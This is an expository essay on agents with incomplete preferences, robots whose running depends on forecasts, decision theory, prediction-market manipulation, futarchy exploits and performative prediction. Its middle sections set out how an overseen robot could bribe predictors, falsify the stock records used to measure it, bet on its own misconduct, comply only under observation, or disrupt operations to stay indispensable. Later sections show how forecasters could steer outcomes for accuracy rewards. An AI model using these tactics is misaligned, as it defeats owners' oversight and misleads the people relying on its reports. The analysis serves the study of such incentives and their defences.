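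### Acting as if the preferences were complete

The rule might protect the agent only by making it behave like a utility maximiser. Petersen replies by distinguishing what an agent may choose from what it must choose. A hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare hay with water has to walk towards one of them. Once it sets off towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred the hay.

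Wentworth objected that this moves the problem to the start, when the agent picks a plan and then acts as if its preferences were complete. He argued that for anyone who wants to use gaps in an AI's preferences to make it safe, the AI's actual behaviour matters more than which plans were permissible.

David and John's two offers support him. Giving up only John's veto gives averages of 2.20 for David and 2.48 for John. Giving up only David's gives 2.00 and 2.76, and giving up both gives 2.08 and 2.72. Keeping both vetoes is worse for each of them than the contract with the random draw, so a pair that looks ahead and can use random draws would not keep both. For each of the other three plans, no alternative is better for both David and John, but each plan fits some utility function. For example, giving up only John's veto fits an agent that values anchovy and pepperoni equally and above mushroom.

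Petersen also replies that the agent may choose differently when it faces the same choice again, which no complete ranking would predict. But if the pair foresees many such evenings, switching gives both a lower average than they could get. Giving up only John's veto on half of the evenings and only David's on the other half yields averages of 2.10 and 2.62, whereas giving up John's every evening and David's on three evenings out of four yields 2.11 and 2.66.

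An agent's preferences are more likely to keep their gaps if it doesn't foresee its choices. A robot that meets offers one at a time might exchange the noisy route for the silent one, exchange it back, and then decline a faster version of the silent route. Thornley's rule allows all three choices. A complete ranking would have to treat the noisy and silent routes as equal, and the robot would then accept the faster silent one. Modelling the robot's preferences as incomplete therefore predicts its behaviour better.

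Petersen examines agents that discover new choices. If the new choices lead only to outcomes the agent already knew about, none of the gaps in its preferences close. If they lead to new outcomes, some gaps close in practice. For example, a pair of subagents that has given up pepperoni for anchovy and then unexpectedly gets the chance to exchange anchovy for mushroom will always refuse, though it has no preference between the two. Petersen proves that this process has a limit when outcomes fall into separate classes and the agent can compare any two outcomes within a class but none across classes: at least one outcome in each class always remains open to arbitrary choice.

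That condition is demanding, and David and John do not meet it. Both rank sausage above everything else, so sausage is comparable with both anchovy and mushroom, even though those two are not comparable with each other. The robot also fails the condition if it would prefer a route that is both faster and quieter to all the others. The limit applies only to gaps that no improvement, however large, would close.

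An agent may also have no reason to keep the gaps in its preferences. An agent that prefers x to y will resist a change that makes it prefer y, because it would later choose what it now considers worse. If it has no preference between them, acquiring one would not lead it to choose anything it now considers worse. Thornley calls this a serious limitation. He has considered training agents to value keeping their present pattern of preferences, but would not want to rely on that.

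### When subagents fail to agree

The contract argument also depends on the members reaching a deal. The random contract gives David and John a gain of only 0.04 each. If the burden of drawing it up outweighed that gain for either of them, they would not sign for a single evening, though a contract covering many evenings might be worth it. They may also dislike the deal itself, for example because they hate leaving dinner to chance, and then completing their preferences could make them worse off.

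Private information can also block agreement. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied a buyer and a seller who each know privately what an item is worth to them, when neither can be sure that the buyer values it more. They proved that, without an outside subsidy, no voluntary trading rule both gives the two reason to report their values honestly and produces a trade whenever there is a gain. If each value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the rule with the largest expected gains has them trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4.

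For David and John, this threatens how they divide the gain more than the gain itself. If John's veto is certain to be lifted, both are better off with any probability between 1/6 and 2/3 of lifting David's. John wants that probability high and David wants it low, so each has a reason to exaggerate how strongly he feels about anchovy, and they could argue until the offers have passed. But the contract that sets it at 1/3 doesn't depend on how strongly either feels, because it leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged and both rank pepperoni above mushroom. They need to know only each other's order of preference and the chances of each offer.

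Different beliefs about those chances are harder to overcome. Suppose John expects the offers described earlier, while David expects mushroom with probability 0.05, anchovy with 0.2 and pepperoni with 0.75. David then thinks he will gain only if the probability of losing his veto is below 2/15 (about 13%), while John thinks he will gain only if it is above 1/6 (about 17%), so no contract of this kind can satisfy both. As Wentworth and Lorell note, people who disagree about probabilities can bet with each other, so some other contract might work.

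Subagents inside one mind might share information more easily than strangers do, but nobody has shown that they can make binding promises. The contract argument is most convincing when a designer or a training process can set all the preferences at once, because then no subagent has to be persuaded and the designer needs only a reason to avoid the waste.

### Gaps without subagents

The argument so far depends on the agent containing subagents that can make a contract with each other. But an agent may contain no such subagents if the gaps in its preferences come from missing information or lack of time. Wentworth replies that the agent would commit itself to the same policy as its imagined subagents would, though he says he has never worked through the mathematics.

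Even the number of members depends on how the agent is described. Two are enough to represent the warehouse robot's preferences, but the theorem that Petersen uses includes every complete ranking that agrees with them. There are five such rankings, because the silent route can come below both noisy routes, level with the slower one, between them, level with the faster one, or above both.

Dividing an agent into subagents explains little unless each subagent is simpler than the whole. The five toppings form ten pairs, of which David and John jointly rank eight and leave two unranked. Describing these preferences as two complete rankings takes twenty comparisons, and helps only because we know independently that there are two people at the table. The customer who wants as many as possible of ten toppings is a better case for subagents, since ten of them account for his preferences over 1,024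 pizzas. This simpler description helps predict his choices, but it would be evidence about the mechanism behind them only if someone found ten such parts.

The actual parts of a working agent may also have no conflict to settle, because the agent controls them. Suppose an assistant program is trying to get its user some caffeine and starts a subprocess to fetch coffee. The coffee machine is broken, so the program switches to tea. In a sensible design, it cancels the subprocess without bargaining with it. A subprocess with its own lasting preference for coffee would instead try to take the user to a café. An observer who modelled the subprocess as a subagent with its own complete preferences would therefore wrongly expect it to resist being cancelled.

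One writer suggests that minds learn to manage their parts because clashes between the parts are so disruptive. A mind might confine a part to a narrow task, monitor it and shut it down when the plan changes. He also thinks that close control weakens the parts, since blocking a few unwanted actions tends to block many useful ways of thinking. A mind might therefore do better to rely on parts that already want to cooperate. He bases these suggestions on his own observation of people and teams, not on measurements. An engineer could test them in a program by cancelling a subtask halfway through and checking whether anything in the system keeps working towards it.

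## How an agent behaves when forecasts decide whether it keeps running

Suppose that each morning a predictor forecasts how the warehouse robot will behave, and the owner switches the robot on only if the forecast is good. The owner used to stop the robot only after it misbehaved, but now the robot can lose its chance to act because of something it hasn't done yet. The predictor may be a person, a program or a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay if some event happens and the price can be read as the event's probability.

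A robot that cares only about end states has no interest in the forecast for its own sake. But it can't bring about the end state it prefers while it is off, so a bad forecast is an obstacle, much like a pallet in the aisle. (A robot trained not to care how long it runs would lack this reason.) It has four ways to deal with the obstacle:

- It can behave well and rely on the predictor to foresee this.
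- It can commit itself to behaving well, for example by fitting a lock that stops it from opening the crates.
- It can change the forecast without changing its conduct, by bribing the predictor, planting false evidence or trading in the market.
- It can change what the predictor measures. If the forecast is about how many crates the stock list will show as missing, the robot can edit the list.

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) study behaviour similar to the last response, in which a learning agent bypasses its intended task by interfering with its own reward signal. The robot that put a photograph over its camera did so because it ranked images. But the robot that edits the stock list may care only about where the crates end up, and falsify the record so it can keep moving them. Tampering with a measurement is therefore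 weak evidence that an agent cares about the measurement.

### When complying pays

Suppose the robot gets 10 units of utility from delivering some goods as instructed, 30 from seizing them and 0 from being off. The predictor examines the robot's policy and correctly predicts, with probability q, what the robot would do once running. The owner switches the robot on if the predictor expects it to comply.

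A robot with the policy of complying gets to run with probability q, so its policy is worth 10q. A robot with the policy of seizing runs only if the predictor makes a mistake, so its policy is worth 30(1 − q). Complying is the better policy when

10q > 30(1 − q), that is, when q > 0.75

At q = 0.9, complying is worth 9 and seizing is worth 3.

By noon the forecast has been made and the robot is running. Nothing the robot does now can change the forecast, and it gets 30 for seizing the goods but only 10 for delivering them. A robot that foresees this incentive, and knows that the predictor foresees it too, has a reason to fit the lock. At q = 0.9, fitting the lock raises the robot's expected payoff from 3 to 9, so the lock is worth up to 6.

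The owner may not need a predictor if the job repeats. Suppose the owner switches the robot off for good after any seizure, and each day's utility counts δ times as much as the previous day's, where δ is the discount factor. Complying every day is worth 10 + 10δ + 10δ² + …, which equals 10/(1 − δ), while seizing at once is worth 30. Complying is worth more when δ is above two thirds.

If the last day is known and there is no predictor, a robot with δ above two thirds complies until the last day and then seizes the goods. If a perfect predictor forecasts each morning what the robot will do that day, the owner won't run it on the last day. The robot then gives up no future earnings by seizing the goods the day before, so the owner won't run it that day either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first day. A robot that makes each decision separately therefore never runs, although it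 could have earned 10 a day by complying.

Now suppose the robot can guarantee its admission by giving up c of its payoff. At q = 0.9, guaranteeing admission and then seizing yields 30 − c, while complying honestly yields 9, so the robot prefers the first option whenever c is below 21. A better predictor hardly helps, since even at q = 1 the robot would give up as much as 20. The owner is protected by a high c. At q = 0.9, a robot that means to comply would give up at most 1, because honest compliance already yields 9 of the possible 10. The owner should worry if the robot gives up much more than that to influence its forecast.

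### Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker

Philosophers have argued about such cases since 1969, when Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem. A transparent box contains $1,000 and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor put the million in the opaque box only if he expected you to take that box alone.

Causal decision theorists evaluate an act by what it would bring about. The $1,000,000 is already in the box or it isn't, and in either case taking both boxes yields $1,000 more, so they take both. Evidential decision theorists evaluate an act by what they should expect if they learned they had performed it. If the predictor is right with probability q, they expect $1,000,000q if they take one box and $1,000,000(1 − q) + $1,000 if they take both, so they take one box if q is above 0.5005. Others ask which policy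 would have been best to have from the start, and they also take one box.

The last two answers differ in Derek Parfit's hitchhiker case. A driver finds a man stranded in the desert and will take him to town only if he expects the man to pay him $100 on arrival. Once they reach town, the man knows he is safe, so paying can neither cause his rescue nor give him new evidence of it. Causal and evidential reasoning therefore both favour keeping the money. A driver who foresees this leaves him in the desert, but would take a man who follows the best policy, because that man would pay on arrival.

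The robot faces Newcomb's problem if it has to choose its plan after the predictor has sealed the forecast but before the owner opens it. Once it is running, it faces the same problem as the hitchhiker in town.

| How the robot decides | Forecast made but unknown to the robot | Robot already running |
|---|---|---|
| Causal: what would this act bring about? | Seize | Seize |
| Evidential: what should I expect, given this act? | Comply if q > 0.75 | Seize |
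| Policy-based: which policy was best from the start? | Comply if q > 0.75 | Comply if q > 0.75 |

A causal theorist can object that the policy-based robot gives up 20 units at noon and gets nothing in return. A defender of the robot answers that robots of this kind are the ones still running at noon. The causal theorist can accept this and recommend fitting the lock earlier, so the two disagree mainly about agents that had no chance to commit beforehand. Philosophers haven't settled which answer rationality requires.

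### What compliance reveals about preferences

All the robots in the table rank end states the same way. At q = 0.9, the policy-based robot leaves the goods alone even if nobody is watching and it will never face another forecast. It acts just like a robot that ranks histories and puts every history with a seizure at the bottom. Rule-following can therefore come from preferences over end states, so it doesn't alone refute the end-state model. It counts only against the model combined with a particular way of deciding. Anyone who uses the model to predict behaviour has to specify how the agent decides as well as what it prefers.

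An observer can distinguish the two robots if the owner replaces the predictor with a coin toss and tells both of them. For the robot that ranks end states, complying is then worth 5 and seizing the goods is worth 15, so it seizes them. The robot with a rule against seizure still complies. This test works only if the robots believe the owner. A robot that suspects the owner will use the result in a later forecast has a reason to comply during the test.

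The predictor also makes the outcome depend on how an agent would act in situations that never arise. If nobody ever presses the stop button, a robot that would obey it and one that would ignore it normally produce the same histories. But if a predictor examines both policies and the owner runs only the obedient robot, the histories differ from the start. An agent that cares only about where the crates end up then has a reason to be one that would obey.

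### What learning agents do

Training shapes the policies of most AI systems, so the behaviour of learning algorithms in these settings is also relevant. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies learners whose environment responds to their policy as well as to their actions. In one example, other drivers learn that a self-driving car always gives way, so they cut in front of it more often.

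In their version of Newcomb's problem, the agent takes only the opaque box with probability p. The predictor can read p, and puts 10 in the opaque box with that same probability. The other box always adds 5. Taking one box therefore yields 10p on average and taking both yields 10p + 5, which is always more. Yet the average for the policy as a whole is

p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

This is highest when the agent always takes one box.

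Bell and colleagues studied learners that estimate the value of each action from past rewards and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. They prove that if such a learner keeps trying every action, ends up with accurate estimates and settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable. A ratifiable policy takes only actions that are best given the policy itself. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is always to take both boxes, which yields 5, whereas always taking one box yields 10. A learner that stops exploring may settle on one box, because it never finds out that taking both would yield more under its current policy.

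A similar calculation for the warehouse gives a worse result. Suppose the robot complies with probability x, and the owner runs it each day with that same probability. Complying yields 10x on average and seizing yields 30x. A learner that keeps exploring can therefore settle only on seizing every time, and by then the owner almost never switches it on. The best policy is to comply three times in four, which averages 11.25 a day, compared with 10 for complying every time. An owner who wants full compliance would need a stricter rule.

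In most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts the act itself with a fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise in a way the predictor fails to foresee. Bell and colleagues note that this is an ordinary learning problem. The learner's experimental acts also change the forecast, so the learner can discover that taking one box goes with more money. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) tried standard learning algorithms on a version of Newcomb's problem and found that they learned the action with the highest expected utility.

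Some learners never settle on a policy. In the Death in Damascus problem, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death waits in whichever city he predicts the man will choose. The best policy is to toss a coin, but a learner that nearly always picks the city with the higher estimated value can't settle on that policy, so its policy keeps changing. Bell and colleagues also simulated rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copied the learner's probabilities, with the penalty for a loss set at ten times the reward for a win. The learners kept switching between moves in longer and longer cycles. A predictor who knows such an agent's current policy may therefore learn little about what its policy will be next month.

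These results cover simple algorithms that assign values to actions, mostly in problems with a single repeated choice. Other designs evaluate whole policies. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) builds a small agent of this kind, which plans for the worst case among the possibilities it considers. In *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) propose testing agents in environments that simulate them and respond to what they would have done. They argue that an agent must reflect on itself to do well in many of these environments. Oesterheld (2019) shows that if an overseer scores an agent's acts by their expected utility, the agent's behaviour may follow either its own decision theory or the overseer's, depending on the situation.

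So the same rewards can lead to opposite behaviour, depending on how long the learner explores and what information the predictor uses. An observer who sees a trained robot seize the goods can't attribute that behaviour entirely to the robot's preferences, because it also reflects how the robot was trained.

### Markets on dismissing chief executives

A chief executive is in a similar position to the robot, since a board may dismiss him if it expects the company to do better without him. In *Markets for Telling CEOs to Step Down* (1996), the economist Robin Hanson proposed using a market to make that forecast. People would trade the company's shares in a second market, where every trade would be void unless the chief executive stepped down within a year. The price there should show what traders expect the company to be worth under somebody else. If it stayed well above the ordinary share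 price, that would suggest he should step down.

Open Philanthropy (2014) recorded that Hanson would create such markets for the Fortune 500 companies if he had the money. In an interview with Hanania, in *Futarchy*, he described markets conditional on whether the board fires the chief executive. FutureSearch's *Dump the CEO, Thirty Years Later* reports that nobody built them. It instead used AI forecasts to compare companies' earnings per share three years ahead with and without a dismissal. The differences were consistently small relative to the uncertainty. If market prices differed as little, an executive might need to move them only slightly to change whether they favoured dismissal.

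The signal can also be wrong when nobody interferes. Suppose a company has a 20% chance of being in a hidden crisis. It is worth 60 if it is in crisis and 100 if it is healthy, and a new chief executive would add 5 in either case. The current one will leave with probability 90% in a crisis and 10% otherwise. Traders who know these figures price the company at about 77 if he leaves and 99 if he stays, because his departure would suggest a crisis. Someone choosing by price would therefore keep him, although replacing him would add 5 to the company's value.

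The executive has the same four options as the robot. He can run the company well, commit himself by accepting pay that depends on the company's value in ten years, buy shares in the market that favours him, or postpone costs until after the contracts pay out.

### Organisations that let markets decide

Hanson's wider proposal, futarchy, is to let markets like these choose policies. MetaDAO, a platform launched in November 2023, applies it to groups that hold funds on a blockchain and issue share-like tokens. As BTC-ECHO's *Der META-Token im Investment-Check* explains, each proposal gets two markets, one that applies if it passes and one that applies if it fails. If the price is higher in the first, the software carries out the proposal. BTC-ECHO says groups have already used these markets to liquidate treasuries and destroy tokens against the founders' wishes.

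A team that raises money in this way depends on what traders expect of it. Carlos, in *Ranger’s ICO starts today, and MetaDAO eyes a reset* (2026), describes a sale that the trading platform Ranger opened that January. Ranger sought at least $6 million for a treasury governed by token holders, and its team would receive $250,000 a month. The minimum would have paid the team for two years if token holders let it continue. The exchange Ordr leaves all decisions about its settings and treasury to such markets and has no plans to change this, according to Blockworks' *ordr.trade Token Transparency Filing*.

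People still hold some power over MetaDAO itself. Blockworks' *MetaDAO Token Transparency Filing* states that no individual has a privileged role in MetaDAO's governance, but it also describes six keys, any three of which can be used to remove or cancel proposals that can't otherwise go through.

### How proposers can exploit conditional markets

*Futarchy* depends on the difference between a token's prices in the "pass" and "fail" markets reflecting what a proposal would cause. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes five ways a proposer can break that link. Its examples are hypothetical and assume that a proposal passes if the "pass" price is at least 2% higher than the "fail" price.

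In one example, a proposer asks for $300,000 for work that would cost him $180,000. A token will be worth $1.00 if the proposal fails, and $0.99 if it passes and he does nothing. He holds the pass price at $1.02 by buying every token that sceptics offer, so he loses $0.03 on each if he then does nothing. If they sell him four million tokens, that loss is $120,000, which is less than the work would cost, so he takes the payment and does nothing. If they sell him ten million, the loss would be $300,000, so he does the work, which makes the tokens worth what he paid. Like the robot that can buy admission, he behaves well only when that is cheaper than supporting the forecast.

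Another proposer wants $1 million for consulting that nobody needs. A token would be worth $0.98 if the proposal passed, so he loses $0.04 on each token he buys to hold the price at $1.02. Sceptics would have to sell him 25 million tokens before he lost more than he gained. Many holders would rather keep their tokens than sell them to avoid a small loss, which limits the opposition.

A proposer can also exploit timing. Suppose a $600,000 advertising campaign has a 20% chance of being worth $1.2 million and is otherwise worth $100,000, for an average loss of $280,000. If traders will learn the outcome while the market is open, the proposal will pass mainly when the news is good. As in the case of the departing executive, traders are therefore correct to value the token in the pass market as if good news were likely, and that can be enough to pass the proposal before the news arrives.

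Withholding details can discourage sceptics from trading. Suppose a sceptic thinks a vague proposal is 60% likely to be bad. Selling would earn her $26,000 if it is bad and lose her $60,000 if it is good. She would expect to lose $8,400 by selling, so she stays out of the market even though she thinks the proposal is probably bad.

The last method is to threaten the group. A firm that supplies trading funds asks for a $500,000 renewal worth only $100,000, and threatens to withdraw its services if the group refuses. This lowers the fail price from $1.00 to $0.965, so a pass price of $0.99 is high enough for the renewal to be approved. Similarly, if the owner compared running the warehouse robot with managing without it, the robot could rearrange the stock so that nobody else could find anything.

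One reader replied that traders would mark the token down by more than such a proposal's direct cost, because passing it would show that the group gives in to extraction. He said he would take 5% to 10% off a token's price for a proposal that took 1% or 2%. The answer was that the same price rule applies to each new proposal, so passing one doesn't make the next more likely to pass. Even if the reader is right, the consulting proposal may still pass. With the token worth $0.95, holding the price costs $0.07 per token, and sceptics still need to sell more than 14 million tokens.

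The suggested defences include letting non-holders bet against proposals, sometimes making the decision at random, and having reviewers reject vague or threatening proposals. Reviewers could abuse this power by passing their own bad proposals and blocking proposals from others. The group would then have to trust the reviewers, which futarchy was meant to make unnecessary.

### How long a manipulated price lasts

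The cost of manipulation depends on how quickly other traders correct the price. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, measured the speed of correction in 817 markets on the website Manifold, where people bet with a currency they could turn into charitable donations. In each market, they chose at random to bet the price up by five percentage points, bet it down by five, or do nothing. The average gap between the raised and lowered markets was about 10 points at first, 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60.

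Markets with more traders recovered faster. Within a week, the gap closed by 33% in markets with at least the median number of traders and by 17% in the others. It closed by 47% where the question also appeared on Metaculus, another forecasting site, and by 23% where it didn't, though this difference was only weakly significant. Metaculus gave traders an independent estimate to compare with the price, so an owner who relies on a market to judge the robot would benefit from publishing a second forecast from another source.

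Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market that would have cost more than about $2 to move. They later repeated the experiment in 110 markets where traders could exchange the currency for dollars, this time shifting prices by four points. Each trade cost them $15.72 on average. The prices partly recovered, but the raised markets stayed above the lowered ones on each of the six days for which they had full records.

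These were small markets, and the other traders had no reason to suspect interference. Traders in a market on a chief executive would know who wanted a high price. In an earlier experiment at racetracks, the effect of large bets disappeared within about 20 minutes, though the experimenter cancelled the bets after about 12. But a real manipulator could trade repeatedly, which Rasooly and Rozzi did not. They also conjecture that a price shift of the same size might last longer in a very large market, because other traders would need more money to reverse it.

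Manipulators can also target the forecasters. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* reports that traders on the website PredictIt created fake polls to fool other forecasters. A robot could offer bribes, and Wüthrich, York and Parkes, in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, work out how large a budget for paying experts has to be to deter them. Suppose a decision changes in proportion to the average of n experts' forecasts, with slope ℓ, and a briber gains v from each unit of change. The budget must then be at least roughly

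v × ℓ² / n

Doubling the slope quadruples the budget. An owner who shortens the robot's shifts gradually as its forecast worsens therefore needs to spend less on honest forecasts than one who reacts sharply to small changes. (Forecasters may also have reasons of their own to misreport.)

### Betting on one's own conduct

An agent that can trade in a market about itself can also act to make its bets succeed. In 2003 a US defence research agency funded the Policy Analysis Market to forecast events such as attacks and regime changes. Critics objected that people could profit by helping to cause the events they had bet on. *What are prediction markets?* recounts that the agency cancelled the programme within a day of the press coverage.

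Chakraborty and Das (2014), in *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*, analyse a market in which two traders, Alice and Bob, bet on the average of two votes they will cast themselves. Alice trades first. Bob may not turn up to trade, in which case he votes honestly. If he is likely enough to trade, Alice moves the price to a fixed level, 0.75 or 0.25 under one common payment rule. If Bob does trade, he moves it the rest of the way to 1 or 0, both vote to match, and they share the profit. Alice's price then shows only which way she thought Bob was leaning. In one of their examples, her price is an honest estimate only if Bob is more than about 95% likely to stay away.

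Bets can also undo the incentive to comply that repeated work gives the warehouse robot. With a discount factor of 0.8, complying every day is worth 50 to the robot and seizing the goods is worth 30, so it complies. Suppose it can buy contracts at 0.10 each that pay 1 if it seizes the goods, and that it values these payments in the same units. With 23 contracts, seizing is worth 30 + 23 × 0.90 = 50.7, and it no longer complies. Large purchases would raise the price and might warn the owner, so the robot would do best to buy slowly. Barring it from the market would help only if the owner could also detect an accomplice trading on its behalf.

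## Whether forecasters stay honest when their forecasts decide what happens

An owner can protect her forecasters from bribes and false evidence and still get dishonest forecasts. Suppose she pays a forecaster only for accuracy and uses its forecasts to decide which robot to run. The forecaster can then earn more by steering her towards the robot whose results are easiest to predict, even if that robot delivers no crates.

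### How a reward for accuracy becomes a reason to steer

Suppose the owner has two robots and runs one of them each day. Robot A has a 60% chance of delivering every crate on time, and robot B has a 10% chance. A forecaster who knows this reports a probability of success for each, and the owner runs the robot with the higher one. She then pays the forecaster 1 minus the squared error of its forecast for that robot, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. If the true chance is p and the forecaster reports r, its average score is

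1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

The last term is the amount the forecaster loses on average by misreporting, which is zero only if r equals p. The payment is therefore a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that an honest report earns the highest average score if the report does not affect the event. The middle term depends on how predictable the event is, so an honest forecast of 0.6 earns 0.76 on average, while one of 0.1 earns 0.91.

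The forecaster therefore does better on days when B runs. It can make B run by reporting 0.05 for A and 0.1 for B. The forecast for A is false, but nobody scores it because A doesn't run.

A different formula for measuring error would not help. In 2010 the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm studied symmetric scoring rules, which pay the same if the labels "success" and "failure" are swapped. They proved that if a decision maker consults one forecaster and always takes the option with the best forecast, no symmetric rule can guarantee honest reports and the best choice.

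The owner could give up symmetry and pay the forecaster a share of her profits, so that it gains when she does. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, notes that this requires her to specify what she values, which is hard outside simple cases. The arrangement can also fail if the outcome changes her values or her ability to report them.

Markets have the same weakness. In a decision market, people trade on what would happen under each option, and the prices determine which option is chosen. Suppose the market pays each trader for improving on the previous price, and the last trader finds A priced correctly at 0.60 and B priced at 0.50. If she leaves A alone, A is chosen and she earns nothing. If she lowers A to 0.05 and B to its true value of 0.10, B is chosen and she earns (0.50 − 0.10)² = 0.16. Brown and McCormick (2026), in *Carroll Mechanisms*, cite Othman and Sandholm's result and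 describe using such markets for real decisions as a hard problem. Brown and McCormick had also tried to design a market for group reasoning, but ran into ways for participants to exploit it.

### Choosing at random, or scoring something else

Yiling Chen and colleagues showed in 2011 that a decision maker can restore honesty by giving every option some chance. Suppose the owner runs the robot with the better forecast on 99% of days and the other on 1%, and divides the forecaster's score by the probability she gave to the robot she ran. If A has the better forecast, the average payment is

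0.99 × (score for A / 0.99) + 0.01 × (score for B / 0.01) = score for A + score for B

The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster gains nothing by changing which robot she favours and does best by being honest about both.

This requires her to run the worse robot on one day in a hundred, which lowers her average success rate from 60% to 59.5%. If she runs it less often, the payments become more erratic. When B runs and fails, an honest forecaster earns 99 if B is run 1% of the time, and 990 if it is run 0.1% of the time. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, give this variance and the large worst-case losses as reasons to look for another method. Few people would also agree to take a disastrous option even once in a thousand times.

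Wang and Pfeiffer suggest asking forecasters to predict something the decision maker already knows. Suppose the owner has privately inspected one of the robots, without telling the forecasters which, and the inspection is right two times in three. The forecasters predict, for each robot, the chance that an inspection would have gone well. If a robot succeeds with probability p, this chance is

(2/3)p + (1/3)(1 − p) = (1 + p)/3

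or about 0.53 for A and 0.37 for B. She scores the forecasts against her inspection, so the scores no longer depend on which robot she runs, and she can always run the better one. In simulations with two options, learning agents trained in this way performed about as well as a statistical model that had all their information. The method requires her to have evidence that the forecasters lack and to report it truthfully. If she has none, she can give one adviser a share of her profits and use his evidence instead, provided he does not collude with the others.

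### Forecasts that change their own event

A forecast can affect an event even when nobody is choosing from a list of options. Researchers call this performative prediction. Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* describes a company building a machine to predict everything. An intern points out that if everyone consults the machine, its answers will change what happens, and the staff begin to worry about self-fulfilling prophecies.

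Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper that publishes an AI system's forecast of a bank run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the published probability is p, the true one becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Three forecasts satisfy f(p) = p: 10%, 60% and 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues call these fixed points and treat them as honest, because the forecaster still believes its forecast after publishing it.

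Under the squared-error score, honest forecasts of 10% and 90% each average 0.91, and an honest forecast of 60% averages 0.76. But the forecaster scores highest, averaging 0.946, by announcing that a run is certain, which raises the true chance of a run to 94.6%. A forecaster rewarded only for accuracy would therefore bring down a bank that probably would have survived an honest forecast of 10%.

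Much weaker influence is enough to make honesty suboptimal. Suppose workers keep the aisles clearer when they expect a robot to succeed, so that each 10 points the forecast rises above 60% adds 4 points to the robot's chance of success. The only honest forecast is 60%, which has an expected score of 0.76. A forecast of 80% raises the true chance to 68% and has an expected score of 0.768. The penalty for a small misreport grows with its square, while the gain from making the event more predictable grows roughly in proportion to the misreport, so the gain is larger when the misreport is small enough.

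Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such cases exist for every strictly proper scoring rule. They also show that if the forecast's influence varies smoothly and at random, an honest forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never the best. But for a squared-error score and two outcomes, the gap between the forecast and the true chance is at most the strength of the influence times the forecast's distance from one half. In the robot example this limit is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, which equals the gap between the forecast of 80% and the true chance of 68%.

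They also simulated forecasts of five outcomes, randomly choosing how the forecast influenced the outcomes in each run. In the 948 runs that finished, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities (the square root of the summed squared differences) averaged 0.100, with a median of 0.076. These were toy models with a simple form of influence, so the figures are weak evidence of how large the errors would be in practice.

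Changing the scoring rule helps only in simple cases. With two outcomes and a known limit on the forecast's influence, a designer can make the errors arbitrarily small, but only if the penalty for misreporting varies enormously with the probability. A forecaster might stand to lose millions of dollars by misreporting a probability near two thirds, but only a few cents by misreporting one near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the errors arbitrarily small.

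### Audits, erased messages and repeated training

In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) adds an audit whose expected penalty grows with the distance between the forecast and the chance the event would have had without the forecaster's influence. The penalty reduces the misreport without eliminating it. In the aisle example, a penalty of 1.8 times the squared misreport lowers the forecaster's best choice from 80% to 62%.

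Chan also considers forecasts that make themselves less likely to come true. A forecast that a candidate will almost certainly win might keep her supporters at home and make the result closer. Forecasters then gain by moderating their forecasts, so a user who does not know how people will respond cannot tell which way to correct the forecast.

Chan proposes paying the forecaster a fixed amount, whatever happens, and subtracting only the audit penalty. The forecaster then does best by reporting the original probability. But the auditor must be able to tell a false forecast from a true one, and the false one may look just as plausible. Chan also says it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm. A forecaster who has to work out the probability may also need a further reason to make the effort.

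Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed a different remedy. A randomising device occasionally erases the forecast before anyone reads it, and the forecaster tries to be accurate only on those occasions, when the forecast cannot affect the event. In the bank example, it would report how likely a run would be if nobody saw the forecast.

That may be useful, but it is not the chance of a run once people have read the newspaper. The method also depends on people behaving normally when a message goes missing. One suggested fix was a chain of forecasters, each predicting what would happen if people received the previous one's forecast.

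Training can also remove the incentive to steer. Developers can adjust the forecast while holding the observed probabilities fixed, publish it, and observe the new probabilities. If they repeat this, the forecasts can settle on a fixed point. In the bank example, a process that starts below 60% settles at 10%, and one that starts above 60% settles at 90%. Both final forecasts are honest, but which one the process reaches depends on where it starts, not on which is safer for the bank. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar result for a model of prediction markets, where prices come close to a fixed point if each trader has little weight.

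### Making forecasters compete

Sometimes no honest forecast exists. Hudson describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the true risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. Any forecast above 70% leads to extra care, which makes the forecast too high, and any other forecast leads to no extra care, which makes it too low. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, which denies these patients the extra care that would probably save them.

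The hospital could ask for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without. An honest forecaster would say 20% with extra care and 90% without, the patient would get the care, and the forecaster would score 0.84. If the forecaster instead claimed that extra care would raise the risk above 90%, the patient would get none, and the forecaster would score 0.91. The hospital is then in the same position as the owner choosing between robots A and B.

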